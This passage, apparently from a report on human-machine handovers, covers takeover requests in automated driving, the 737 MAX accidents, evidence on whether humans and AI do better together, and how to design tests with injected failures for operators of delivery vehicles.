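UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which lets drivers stop watching the road on a motorway but requires them to respond when the car issues a "transition demand", a request to take back control. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the regulation in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h and later raised the limit to 130 km/h. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop beforehand if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

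The car must make the warning more intense within four seconds of the takeover request. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. Unless there is a severe failure, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre. Mercedes-Benz also gives drivers 10 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues' simulator paper.

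The regulation also partly covers readiness and understanding. The car has to monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as eye closure and movement. When she takes hold of the wheel after a request, the car must also confirm that she is attentive, for instance from the direction of her gaze, before the automation switches off. Like eye tracking in an awareness test, this check can't confirm that she understands the situation.

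On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. The first, draft Regulation 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in its agreement object by late January 2027, six months after a notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The second is a global technical regulation under an agreement that includes the United States. Each country then decides whether to bring all or part of it into its own law, according to the US road-safety agency NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

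The new texts cover many more kinds of vehicle than Regulation 157, so their requirements are broader. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft's driving requirements as general and qualitative, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Guidance on how manufacturers should show compliance is therefore important.

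In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response, what happens when the system can't continue. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal removed references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Manufacturers would instead explain their choice and number of scenarios. This flexibility is useful, but a manufacturer that tests many scenarios on a few quick drivers could miss the slow responses that cause most failures.

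According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, another proposal for the guidance would accept a transfer of control to the person on standby as a suitable response to instructions from a road-safety agent, such as the flagger at the delivery vehicle's roadworks. The driver would then have to understand the flagger's signal as well as the car's request, which a test with only an alarm and an empty road wouldn't measure.

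### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation's best-known failure of this kind, the manufacturer had assumed how pilots would respond rather than testing it under realistic conditions. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both aircraft, a false reading from one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down as if the plane were close to stalling. MCAS operated only while the pilots were flying by hand, so this wasn't an ordinary handover, but they still had to take control of the stabiliser from the software in time.

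According to a September 2019 safety recommendation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column, and use switches on it to reset the stabiliser. If the problem continued, Boeing assumed they would follow a memorised procedure. A US House committee's 2020 report on the MAX adds that Boeing assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

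Those assumptions affected the whole safety assessment. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 final report that, because of this rating, Boeing did not have to do a more detailed failure analysis, and that the assumptions about pilots helped make it seem acceptable to rely on a single sensor.

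Where testers inject a fault can matter as much as which fault they choose. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots felt the nose drop without the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off.

The Lion Air crew faced all of those warnings at once. The captain's control column shook from take-off to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Each time the captain corrected the stabiliser, MCAS moved it again five seconds later, more than 20 times. The pilots' manual didn't explain MCAS. The captain handed over the controls while the first officer was looking for the right checklist, and the first officer's smaller corrections could not keep the nose up.

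A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser's motor after several activations and reached their destination. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but they were then flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand. The NTSB later objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little weight to the crew's actions, including leaving the engines at take-off power. The crews' actions affected the outcomes, but a safety assessment has to account for nearly all crews, including those who are confused or make an ordinary mistake.

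The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after changes to the software and pilot training. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts from a failure together affect pilots' responses, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about those responses. The software changes probably matter most for the time condition, because they give pilots more time and less to do.

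### Bainbridge's argument

The MAX pilots were the backup for a failure they had never practised. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to put people in this position. She wrote that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Operators end up monitoring a machine that usually works and taking over when it doesn't.

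Bainbridge gave several reasons why people are poorly prepared to take over from automation. They find it hard to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, and their manual skills fade without practice. They also lose track of the situation. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no such preparation and may need more skill than normal operation requires. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

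This is close to Endsley's automation conundrum, and it applies to driver assistance too. A presentation published by the ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency, warns that a system may be so reliable that the driver is unavailable when needed.

Some handovers may still succeed despite the problem Bainbridge describes. Airline pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators, and the one-second improvement on a second takeover suggests that even brief practice can help drivers. The delivery company could send its operators staged calls to keep them in practice. But car owners have no employer to schedule that practice, and a manufacturer that relies on them as a backup can't assume they will arrange it themselves.

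### Stopping without help

One reply to Bainbridge is that safety shouldn't depend on a person taking over. If nobody responds, the machine should reach a safe stop by itself. Regulation 157 already requires this as a backup, so the 3.3% of drivers in the example who miss the 10-second limit would cause unplanned stops rather than crashes. When a vehicle with nobody aboard loses its link to the control room, such a stop may be the only safe response. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles leave out systems for monitoring whether a driver is available.

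This is a strong reply for cars, but stopping safely is demanding. The car has to keep driving competently after it finds that it can't continue. If it holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it travels about 200 metres from 60 km/h and 525 metres from 130 km/h. At the higher speed limit in Regulation 157, a car therefore has to detect problems much further ahead. To handle sudden faults, it needs backup sensors, brakes, steering and power, which add to its price. A manufacturer that can't provide all this may have to restrict the system to slower roads or better weather.

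A stopped car can also be dangerous. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal under which a car whose driver doesn't respond would try to stop at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure made that unsafe. Stopping in the lane may then be the better choice, but on a fast road it leaves the occupants in the path of traffic. The example fleet would make 33 unplanned stops a day.

Regulators may not find out how often such stops cause trouble. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft UN text required no report when a vehicle completed its fallback stop in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way, according to a summary of SAE's proposal to revise the reporting rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Without such reports, a manufacturer could reduce its count of failed handovers by having its cars stop more often, and the resulting danger to other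 drivers might not appear in the figures.

Some machines cannot safely stop when they fail. An airliner has to keep flying until it can land, and a surgical robot that freezes mid-operation may endanger the patient. Mavridou and colleagues describe a robot that, when it fails, enters a safe mode "and/or" alerts the human. Either might be enough for a warehouse robot. For an aircraft, designers have to specify what the safe mode does and how long it can last, because the crew still has to land the plane.

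Relying on a safe stop also shifts responsibility. The Department of Defense warns that when a machine acts without human control, safety responsibilities and risks move from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A manufacturer that had promised its car would stop safely without the driver could no longer blame a crash on a driver who was slow to take over.

After the vehicle stops, people still have to decide whether it can continue, drive it away or send a tow truck, and reassure any passengers. They may have minutes rather than seconds to respond, which gives them a much better chance of understanding the situation before they act. But if many vehicles need help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut, control room staff may still not respond in time.

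## Whether person and machine do better together

An operator who takes over in time can still make things worse if the machine would have done the right thing without her. To find out whether working together helps, testers have to compare *joint performance*, the result a person and a machine achieve together, with what each can do alone.

### Two standards for joint performance

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards. A person and machine working together achieve *augmentation* if they do better than the person alone, and *synergy* if they also do better than the machine alone.

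In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, those who used their usual resources averaged 75% on diagnostic problems. Clinicians who worked with a custom GPT system averaged 85% if it gave its opinion first and 82% if it gave its opinion after theirs. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the pairs' scores. The pairs achieved augmentation because they outperformed clinicians without the AI, but they showed no sign of synergy because they did not outperform the AI alone.

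The right standard depends on the alternative. Augmentation is enough when a person has to make the decision anyway for legal, ethical or safety reasons, as with the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches. A regulator reviewing that rule would still want to know whether the two people improve on the software. Synergy is the right standard when the machine could do the job alone. If the delivery company could let its vehicles choose their own paths through roadworks, it should want evidence that paying operators to approve those paths improves the results.

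For some tasks, comparing the pair with the person or the machine alone doesn't work well, because neither can do the task alone. A delivery vehicle that has found no drivable path can't continue without help, and an operator in a control room can't deliver parcels without the vehicle. Testers then need a fixed threshold, such as 95% correct decisions within 30 seconds. They also need one when the comparison does work, because a pair can do better than either member alone and still be too dangerous to use.

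Whether person and machine do better together also depends on what testers measure, such as accuracy or speed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomized study in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for trials as accurately as people reading the charts by hand, but in much less time.

Working conditions matter too. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI was 85% accurate. Every worker scored lower than that alone and improved with the AI's advice. The researchers counted workers as successful collaborators if they scored above 85% with that advice. When other people could see how much workers relied on the AI, about a quarter of those who would otherwise have succeeded did not.

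### An example with 1,000 cases

Operator A in the earlier signal detection example rejects 60% of the vehicle's wrong paths and 5% of its right ones. Over 1,000 roadworks with 100 wrong proposals (the figures are invented), she corrects 60 errors and replaces 45 right paths with wrong ones, which leaves 85 errors. If she would make 150 errors choosing paths without the vehicle's proposals, the pair achieves synergy, because it makes fewer errors than either she or the vehicle would alone.

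Engineers then improve the vehicle so that it makes only 40 errors. The operator has learned that it is usually right and watches less closely. She corrects only 12 errors and spoils 48 of the 960 right answers:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's errors alone | 100 | 40 |
| Errors the operator corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Right answers she spoils | 45 | 48 |
| Errors the pair makes | 85 | 76 |

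The operator and vehicle have improved as a pair, but together they now make nearly twice as many errors as the vehicle alone. A company would miss this if it compared the pair only with the pair's past results or with the operator alone.

The operator's inattention accounts for only a third of the 36 extra errors. If she had still corrected 60% of the vehicle's errors, she would have fixed 24 and spoiled 48, leaving 64. The larger problem is that a better machine gives her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. She reduces the number of errors only if:

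share of errors corrected × machine's errors > share of right answers spoiled × machine's right answers

At 60% and 5%, that is true only while the vehicle makes more than about 77 errors in 1,000.

The example assumes that every path is clearly right or wrong, and that when the operator rejects a wrong path she always ends up with a right one, and vice versa. In practice she might reject a good path and choose another good one, which would only take more time. The example also assumes that she rejects the same share of right paths after the update, but a less watchful operator might reject fewer paths of both kinds. If that share also halved, to 2.5%, the pair would make 52 errors, which is still more than 40.

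The comparison depends most on the assumption that all errors are equally bad. After the update, the operator and vehicle together follow 28 wrong paths, compared with 40 for the vehicle alone, but they also reject 48 right ones. The company should keep the operator if following a wrong path is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it almost certainly is near a road crew.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* provides experimental evidence that people become less watchful as machines improve. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. The recruiters knew how good their AI was. Those with better AI put in less effort, followed its recommendations more automatically and judged applicants less accurately than those with worse AI. Joint performance therefore fell as the AI improved,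 whereas in the 1,000-case example it only failed to keep up with the machine. More experienced recruiters, who were better able to improve on the AI's advice, accounted for most of the effect.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking a case takes effort, so people check only when the AI's advice leaves them unsure enough to make it worthwhile. A more precise AI leaves them unsure less often, so they check less and accept its advice in some cases where it is wrong. In the model, joint accuracy first falls as the AI improves, then rises, since a perfect AI needs no checking.

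### What the experiments have found

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, human-machine pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 (augmentation), but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (no synergy).

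Human-machine pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (an effect size of 0.27), but did better when people created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it was based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Pairs did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the same set-up was used to detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together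 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The arithmetic of the 1,000 cases may also help explain the difference, since a weaker machine leaves more errors to correct.

The review mostly covered AI from before the current generation of language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall gain or loss across its studies from 2022 and 2023. This might have suggested that the losses were disappearing as AI improved.

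Newer evidence doesn't support that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. They did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. The second comparison uses only 171 effect sizes, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, with only small checks by people. The analysis also excluded work that wasn't peer reviewed, so many of the models it covers were probably out of date when it was published.

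Pairs did better by both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 review found no significant effect of dividing the work, though only three of its experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. Dividing the work is still worth testing at the delivery company, where operators could report what the flagger is signalling and leave the steering to the vehicle, instead of approving whole paths.

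*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why synergy is so rare. It compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and these were hard to identify because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. Choosing between the two answers by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

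Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people did not improve significantly.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested 416 people on 3,957 items, many of them AI oversight tasks such as spotting unsafe plans. They measured the same two quantities as the 1,000-case example. Groups of three people working without help were right and the AI model Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to pick would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The automatic methods they tried for picking between the answers did slightly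 worse on average than the better single source.

People who had help from the AI were less useful as a check on it. Groups that saw Sonnet's top three answers correctly answered 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for groups without help. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy was 81.2% with help and 89.7% without. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the lower accuracy. They also chose tasks on which models did poorly, so people may have less to contribute on other tasks.

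A person and a machine sometimes do better together than either does alone, and the clearest recent example is again a writing task. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations of end-of-life care. About 85% of the ratings for AI drafts that physicians had revised were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for physicians alone and 53% for the AI alone. The study used written scenarios at a single centre, and a high rating doesn't show that a family understood the explanation. By contrast, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that the best model's forecasts of how new ventures would perform did not improve when averaged with the best human's, although the people and models never worked together.

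### When an update breaks what users have learned

An update can also lower joint performance even if the operator stays just as watchful, because she may be watching for the wrong errors. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she accepts those errors because she still trusts the software for that group.

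Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with an online game in which people judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept an AI's advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves and earn nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, and it made its mistakes on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares. Always accepting its advice would earn nothing on average, so players had to learn when to trust it.

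Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received a new version that was right 85% of the time. Their scores rose if it made no new kinds of error, but if it made new kinds, they scored lower than players who had kept the old version, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

The payments show how costly an outdated rule can be. A player who knows exactly when to trust the old version accepts its advice on 80% of objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all of the new version's errors fall on objects she trusts. Until she notices, she accepts right advice on 65% of objects and wrong advice on 15%:

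0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object

Players learned after every decision whether the AI had been right. Real operators often don't get that feedback, so they may take longer to adjust. But the game also prevented players from using any expertise of their own, and expertise might help a real operator catch a new kind of error.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. When they retrained a simple model for predicting deaths in hospital on more data, it became better at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would survive, but it kept only 40% of the old model's correct answers. Adding a penalty for new errors during training made updates more compatible, and the first gains in compatibility came with little loss of accuracy.

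Current language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates to small open models. On 164 programming problems, each updated model failed 10 to 17 that the older version had solved. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found similar losses in six model families that judged search results, even where overall accuracy improved. These studies show that incompatible updates are common, but neither involved users, so they don't measure how much such updates harm joint performance.

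A later experiment with people gave a milder result than the game. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people search for matches to Civil War portraits, using either an old or a much better face-recognition model. Participants were right only 49% of the time about whether the model had changed between searches, no better than guessing. With the new model they recognised 63% of the true matches on their screens, up from 56%, and their other error rates hardly changed.

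Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement, but their measure leaves out matches the model never displayed. The old model found 54% of the true matches and the new one 76%. Multiplying these figures by the share that people recognised suggests the pair's success rate rose from roughly 30% to 48%. The update seems to have helped considerably, perhaps because users had to inspect each face anyway and didn't depend on a learned rule about when to trust the model.

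Users may not notice a harmful update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Operators therefore need to know which cases the system now handles differently, not just that its software has changed.

### Should evaluators test the machine alone?

Most AI benchmarks compare a machine working alone with a person working alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that this steers developers towards replacing people, with harmful effects on wages, skills and human control. It also gives developers little reason to build systems that ask useful questions, admit uncertainty or help people learn. They want evaluators to ask how much more a person can achieve with the AI, and propose three tiers of testing:

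- **Machine alone:** fast, cheap tests of basic capability.
- **Simulated people:** tests with stand-ins for users, at moderate cost, while developers refine how people and the AI work together.
- **Real people:** slower and more expensive tests for systems that are close to deployment.

They concede that autonomous driving "absolutely needs robust, standalone evaluation". A driverless car has to brake for a pedestrian whether or not anyone in the control room is paying attention. But they point out that people still share the road with the car, monitor fleets and take over at the system's limits, so standalone tests are not enough.

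The case for relying mainly on standalone tests is practical. A developer can run a fixed set of problems overnight, and a competitor can repeat the test under the same conditions. Tests with human participants cost more, and their results are harder to repeat. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share testing platforms, recruit participants through crowdsourcing and use standard methods to allow for differences between people. These measures would reduce the cost but not remove it.

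Speed is harder to deal with, because a study of people may describe a model that nobody uses any more by the time it is finished. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements, three per item in each of three conditions. A third came from people working without help, and these remain useful when a new model appears. The rest, almost 24,000, depend on the models that helped, so researchers would have to collect them again.

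Even a comparison with people working alone can become unreliable if people don't want to work without the machine. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, had found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower in early 2025. It began a larger study that August, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. Lower pay than in the first study may also have discouraged participation. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated the benefits of AI.

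Tests with simulated people could keep up with new models, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. Those are some of the main reasons human-machine pairs fail, so a simulated operator who never tires could make an arrangement look safer than it is.

These are good reasons to test the machine alone first and often, but its score can't substitute for a measure of joint performance. The recruiters with better AI made worse decisions, which nobody would have predicted from tests of the AI alone. Standalone tests are still needed to establish synergy between a person and a machine. In the first benchmark that Kulveit and colleagues propose, programmers would fix real software problems alone or with an AI, either working together or taking turns, and the AI would also work alone.

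The delivery company could use a standalone test to decide when to test operators again. After each update, it could run the old and new software on the same recorded roadworks and find the cases that only the old version got right. If there are many, or if any are dangerous, it should test operators on those cases before releasing the update. But the company also needs to test operators at regular intervals, even if its updates are fully compatible. In the 1,000-case example, all 40 remaining errors could have been among the original 100. The update would then have had a perfect compatibility score, but the operator would still have made the results less accurate.

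## Choosing scenarios, participants and sample sizes

Before testing its operators, the delivery company has to decide which situations to stage, who should take part and how many trials to run. A poor choice on any of these can make the system look safer than it is. For example, if the company's ten best operators handle ordinary roadworks correctly on a sunny morning, that is only weak evidence that a tired newcomer would respond correctly to a frozen camera picture.

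### Finding ways to fail

Past incidents are an obvious source of scenarios, but a new system has few of them. Testers can also work out in advance how the person and the machine could fail together. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which experts used before the flight test of an uncrewed aircraft. The Department of Defense describes four steps, which the delivery company could apply to roadworks:

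1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is an injured road worker, and one hazard is a vehicle entering the lane while the flagger is holding back its side.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. For example, the operator sends the vehicle a release command and receives a camera picture.
3. Identify how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

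STPA sorts unsafe commands into four categories. For the release command, they might look like this:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The lane is clear, but the operator doesn't release the vehicle and traffic backs up |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The operator releases the vehicle while the flagger is holding traffic |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator decides correctly, but the flagger has turned her sign by the time the command arrives |
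| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The operator's approved path stays in force after a worker steps into the lane |

An operator might release a vehicle at a dangerous moment because the picture froze while the sign still showed "slow". She might also release the wrong one of two vehicles at the same roadworks, or assume that a released vehicle will still obey the flagger. No component has broken in the last two cases, so a list of component faults would not include them.

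STPA gives no probabilities, so the company has to decide which scenarios matter most. The Department of Defense also warns that the quality of the results can vary widely with the analysts' expertise.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method that concentrates on the information passing between person and machine. Analysts draw the steps by which each of them observes, interprets, decides and acts, and mark every point where one passes something to the other. They then examine each point through "lenses", which are sets of questions about what could go wrong there. A lens on human intent asks whether people use the machine's output as its designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. A lens on machine behaviour covers six properties of the output:

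- accuracy
- bias, meaning a pattern in the errors
- variability when the input stays the same
- stability when the input changes slightly
- how the machine handles and reports uncertainty
- robustness near the edge of the conditions it was designed for

Analysts next make each general failure specific to their system, and trace its causes and effects through the diagram.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to speed up the landing of an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. The AI's recommendations might keep changing or take too long to understand, and controllers who met this problem repeatedly might stop reading them or accept them without understanding them. The example shows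 how the method works, but Larwood and colleagues don't compare it with other methods, so nobody knows how many failures it would find that STPA would miss.

The delivery company could use both. Suppose the console labels each lane "clear" or "blocked", and the label flickers whenever the flagger half turns her sign. That is a stability failure. Operators learn to ignore the label and rely on the camera picture, which leaves them with nothing to check the picture against when it freezes. The company could combine these problems in one test scenario:

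> In the last hour of a shift, vehicle 7 requests release at roadworks. Its lane label has changed four times in 20 seconds. The flagger is holding traffic, but the picture froze while her sign still read "slow", and the only clue is the stopped clock in its corner. Two other calls are waiting. The correct response is to hold the vehicle.

The company also needs a version in which the picture is live and the lane really is clear.

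### Why testers inject rare failures

Testers would wait a long time for the picture to freeze by itself. If it freezes in one call in 2,000 (an invented figure) and an operator takes 24 calls an hour, she will see a frozen picture about once every 83 hours. Watching her deal with 15 of them would take about 1,250 hours. Testers therefore cause failures deliberately, which is called injecting them.

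The Department of Defense recommends a related software technique, failure path testing. Testers cause problems such as a slow network, a crash or an invalid input, and check whether the system gives a suitable error message and recovers. Much of this can run automatically, but testers need to include an operator to find out whether the operator understands the message and responds correctly.

Testers should inject the failure as close to its source as they can. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS didn't do this, and the delivery company would make a similar mistake if it simulated a network fault just by showing operators a still image. A real fault might also delay the operators' commands or set off alerts from five other vehicles.

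Testers should also keep recording after the operator has dealt with the failure. The National Academies describe simulation research that measured the people and the machine before, during and after a disturbance. In the control room, an operator might handle a frozen picture well and then spend so long checking the next few pictures that other vehicles have to wait.

A serious drawback of injecting failures is that people behave differently when they expect them. The effect can be large even for an operator who behaves sensibly. Suppose her sensitivity, d′, is 1.9, and missing a wrong path is 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If 20% of the paths in a test are wrong, her best criterion is −0.85, and she catches about 96% of the wrong paths. If only 1% are wrong in service, her best criterion is 0.84, and she catches about 54%. Her sensitivity is the same in both cases, but she needs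 stronger evidence to reject a path when errors are rare. Real operators may not adjust this fully, but if they adjust at all, the test will overstate how many errors they catch in service.

A test can also make people less careful. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives the hypothetical example of a participant who doesn't check a component's expiry date because he doesn't expect a test to include expired parts. FDA allows manufacturers to classify such an error as a "test artifact", but warns that a test with many of them may need repeating under more realistic conditions.

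The best way to keep operators from anticipating injected failures is to make the failures rare. The delivery company could tell operators that faults may occur, without saying which or when, and stage one frozen picture in a full simulated shift. An operator's first response is the most informative, because afterwards she will be watching the clock in the corner for another freeze. Similarly, FDA recommends only one attempt per person when testing defibrillators for public use, because someone using one in an emergency won't have had several tries. However, this approach gives the company only one useful result from each operator for each kind of surprise.

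### Matching the test to the person's role

The Department of Defense advises testers to choose different tests depending on whether a person is in, on or out of the loop.

When a person in the loop approves each decision, the test should focus on whether the interface explains the machine's recommendation well enough for an informed choice. The delivery company could show operators right and wrong paths, with the flagger visible in some trials and hidden in others. If operators approve the same paths whether or not the flagger is visible, they aren't using the picture of the flagger.

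The test also has to give operators only as much time as they will have in service, because unlimited time would hide the effects of time pressure. The Department of Defense gives the example of missile defence, where an operator may have too little time to respond effectively and may either trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it. An operator who trusts it blindly approves each decision without adding any judgement.

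When a person is on the loop, testers check the machine's alerts and the person's responses. They should include false alerts as well as real ones. In another of FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms. A test with only real alerts would not reveal this problem. The company should also include problems that the vehicle fails to detect, to see whether operators notice them without an alert.

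When people are out of the loop, the Department of Defense recommends checking that the system makes accurate decisions within the scope of a person's instructions. Suppose the fleet manager tells the vehicles to stay out of School Road until four o'clock. A vehicle could follow the instruction exactly and still block the parents' cars by waiting at the end of the road. Testers can check automatically whether the vehicle entered the road before four, but the manager has to judge whether the result was what she meant.

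The delivery vehicle moves between these arrangements, so the company has to test the transitions too. Trials should start while the vehicle is driving alone, because a trial that starts with a call already on the operator's screen can't show whether the vehicle called early enough. They should end after the vehicle has left the roadworks, because stopping when the operator sends a command would miss cases where she wrongly believes the vehicle has driven on. In some trials nobody should answer the call, so testers can see what the vehicle does without help.

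### From simulation to live trials

Testers usually start with cheap simulations and add real equipment in stages. Hobbs and colleagues describe these stages for spacecraft. The software first controls a simple simulated spacecraft, then a more detailed one. It then runs on the processor that will fly, and later commands real parts such as the control board and the wheels that turn the spacecraft. Before testing in orbit, engineers can also use robots to imitate a spacecraft's movements, with perhaps one metre in the laboratory representing a kilometre in space.

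Hobbs and colleagues applied most of these stages to a small satellite whose neural network had to keep a sensor pointed at a target and away from the Sun. Before the flight, they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with other hardware. The processor tests exposed a calculation error and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. When the team later reran the ground tests with the flight's actual starting conditions, the results closely matched the satellite's behavior in orbit.

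At every stage, the simulator responded to the software's decisions instead of playing back recorded data. This also matters when testing human operators, because a recording of roadworks can show whether an operator makes the right first decision, but not how she recovers from a wrong one. The recorded flagger won't react to what she does.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend bringing people in while engineers are still building prototypes. Designers can then use what they learn to change the whole system. As the system matures, the same simulators can help train operators. The satellite example is about software and hardware, so it doesn't show whether simulations predict operators' behaviour equally well.

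One of its results would be a good starting point for such a test. A monitoring program predicted that the satellite would stop meeting its pointing requirement. The predicted performance began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, and the satellite missed the requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That would give an operator nearly six minutes to prepare, but only a test with operators could show whether they would notice the drop and respond usefully.

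The delivery company could begin by showing a few operators a rough console and asking them to talk through what they would do. Next, it could run full simulated shifts with injected failures. It could then stage roadworks on a closed site, with real vehicles and trained staff playing the flaggers, before a limited trial on public streets.

On the closed site, a separate safety system should be able to stop the vehicle before it reaches anyone. This lets testers try risky situations more safely, but it can also hide mistakes. If the safety system stops a vehicle that an operator has wrongly released, the company should still record a failure.

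Few dangerous failures will occur in the live trials, so the company will depend on the simulator for most of its evidence about them. It should therefore compare how operators handle ordinary calls in the simulator and in the live trials. If they take 12 seconds to decide in the simulator and 20 seconds on site, the simulator lacks something that slows them down, and its results for frozen pictures are probably too optimistic as well.

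### Choosing participants

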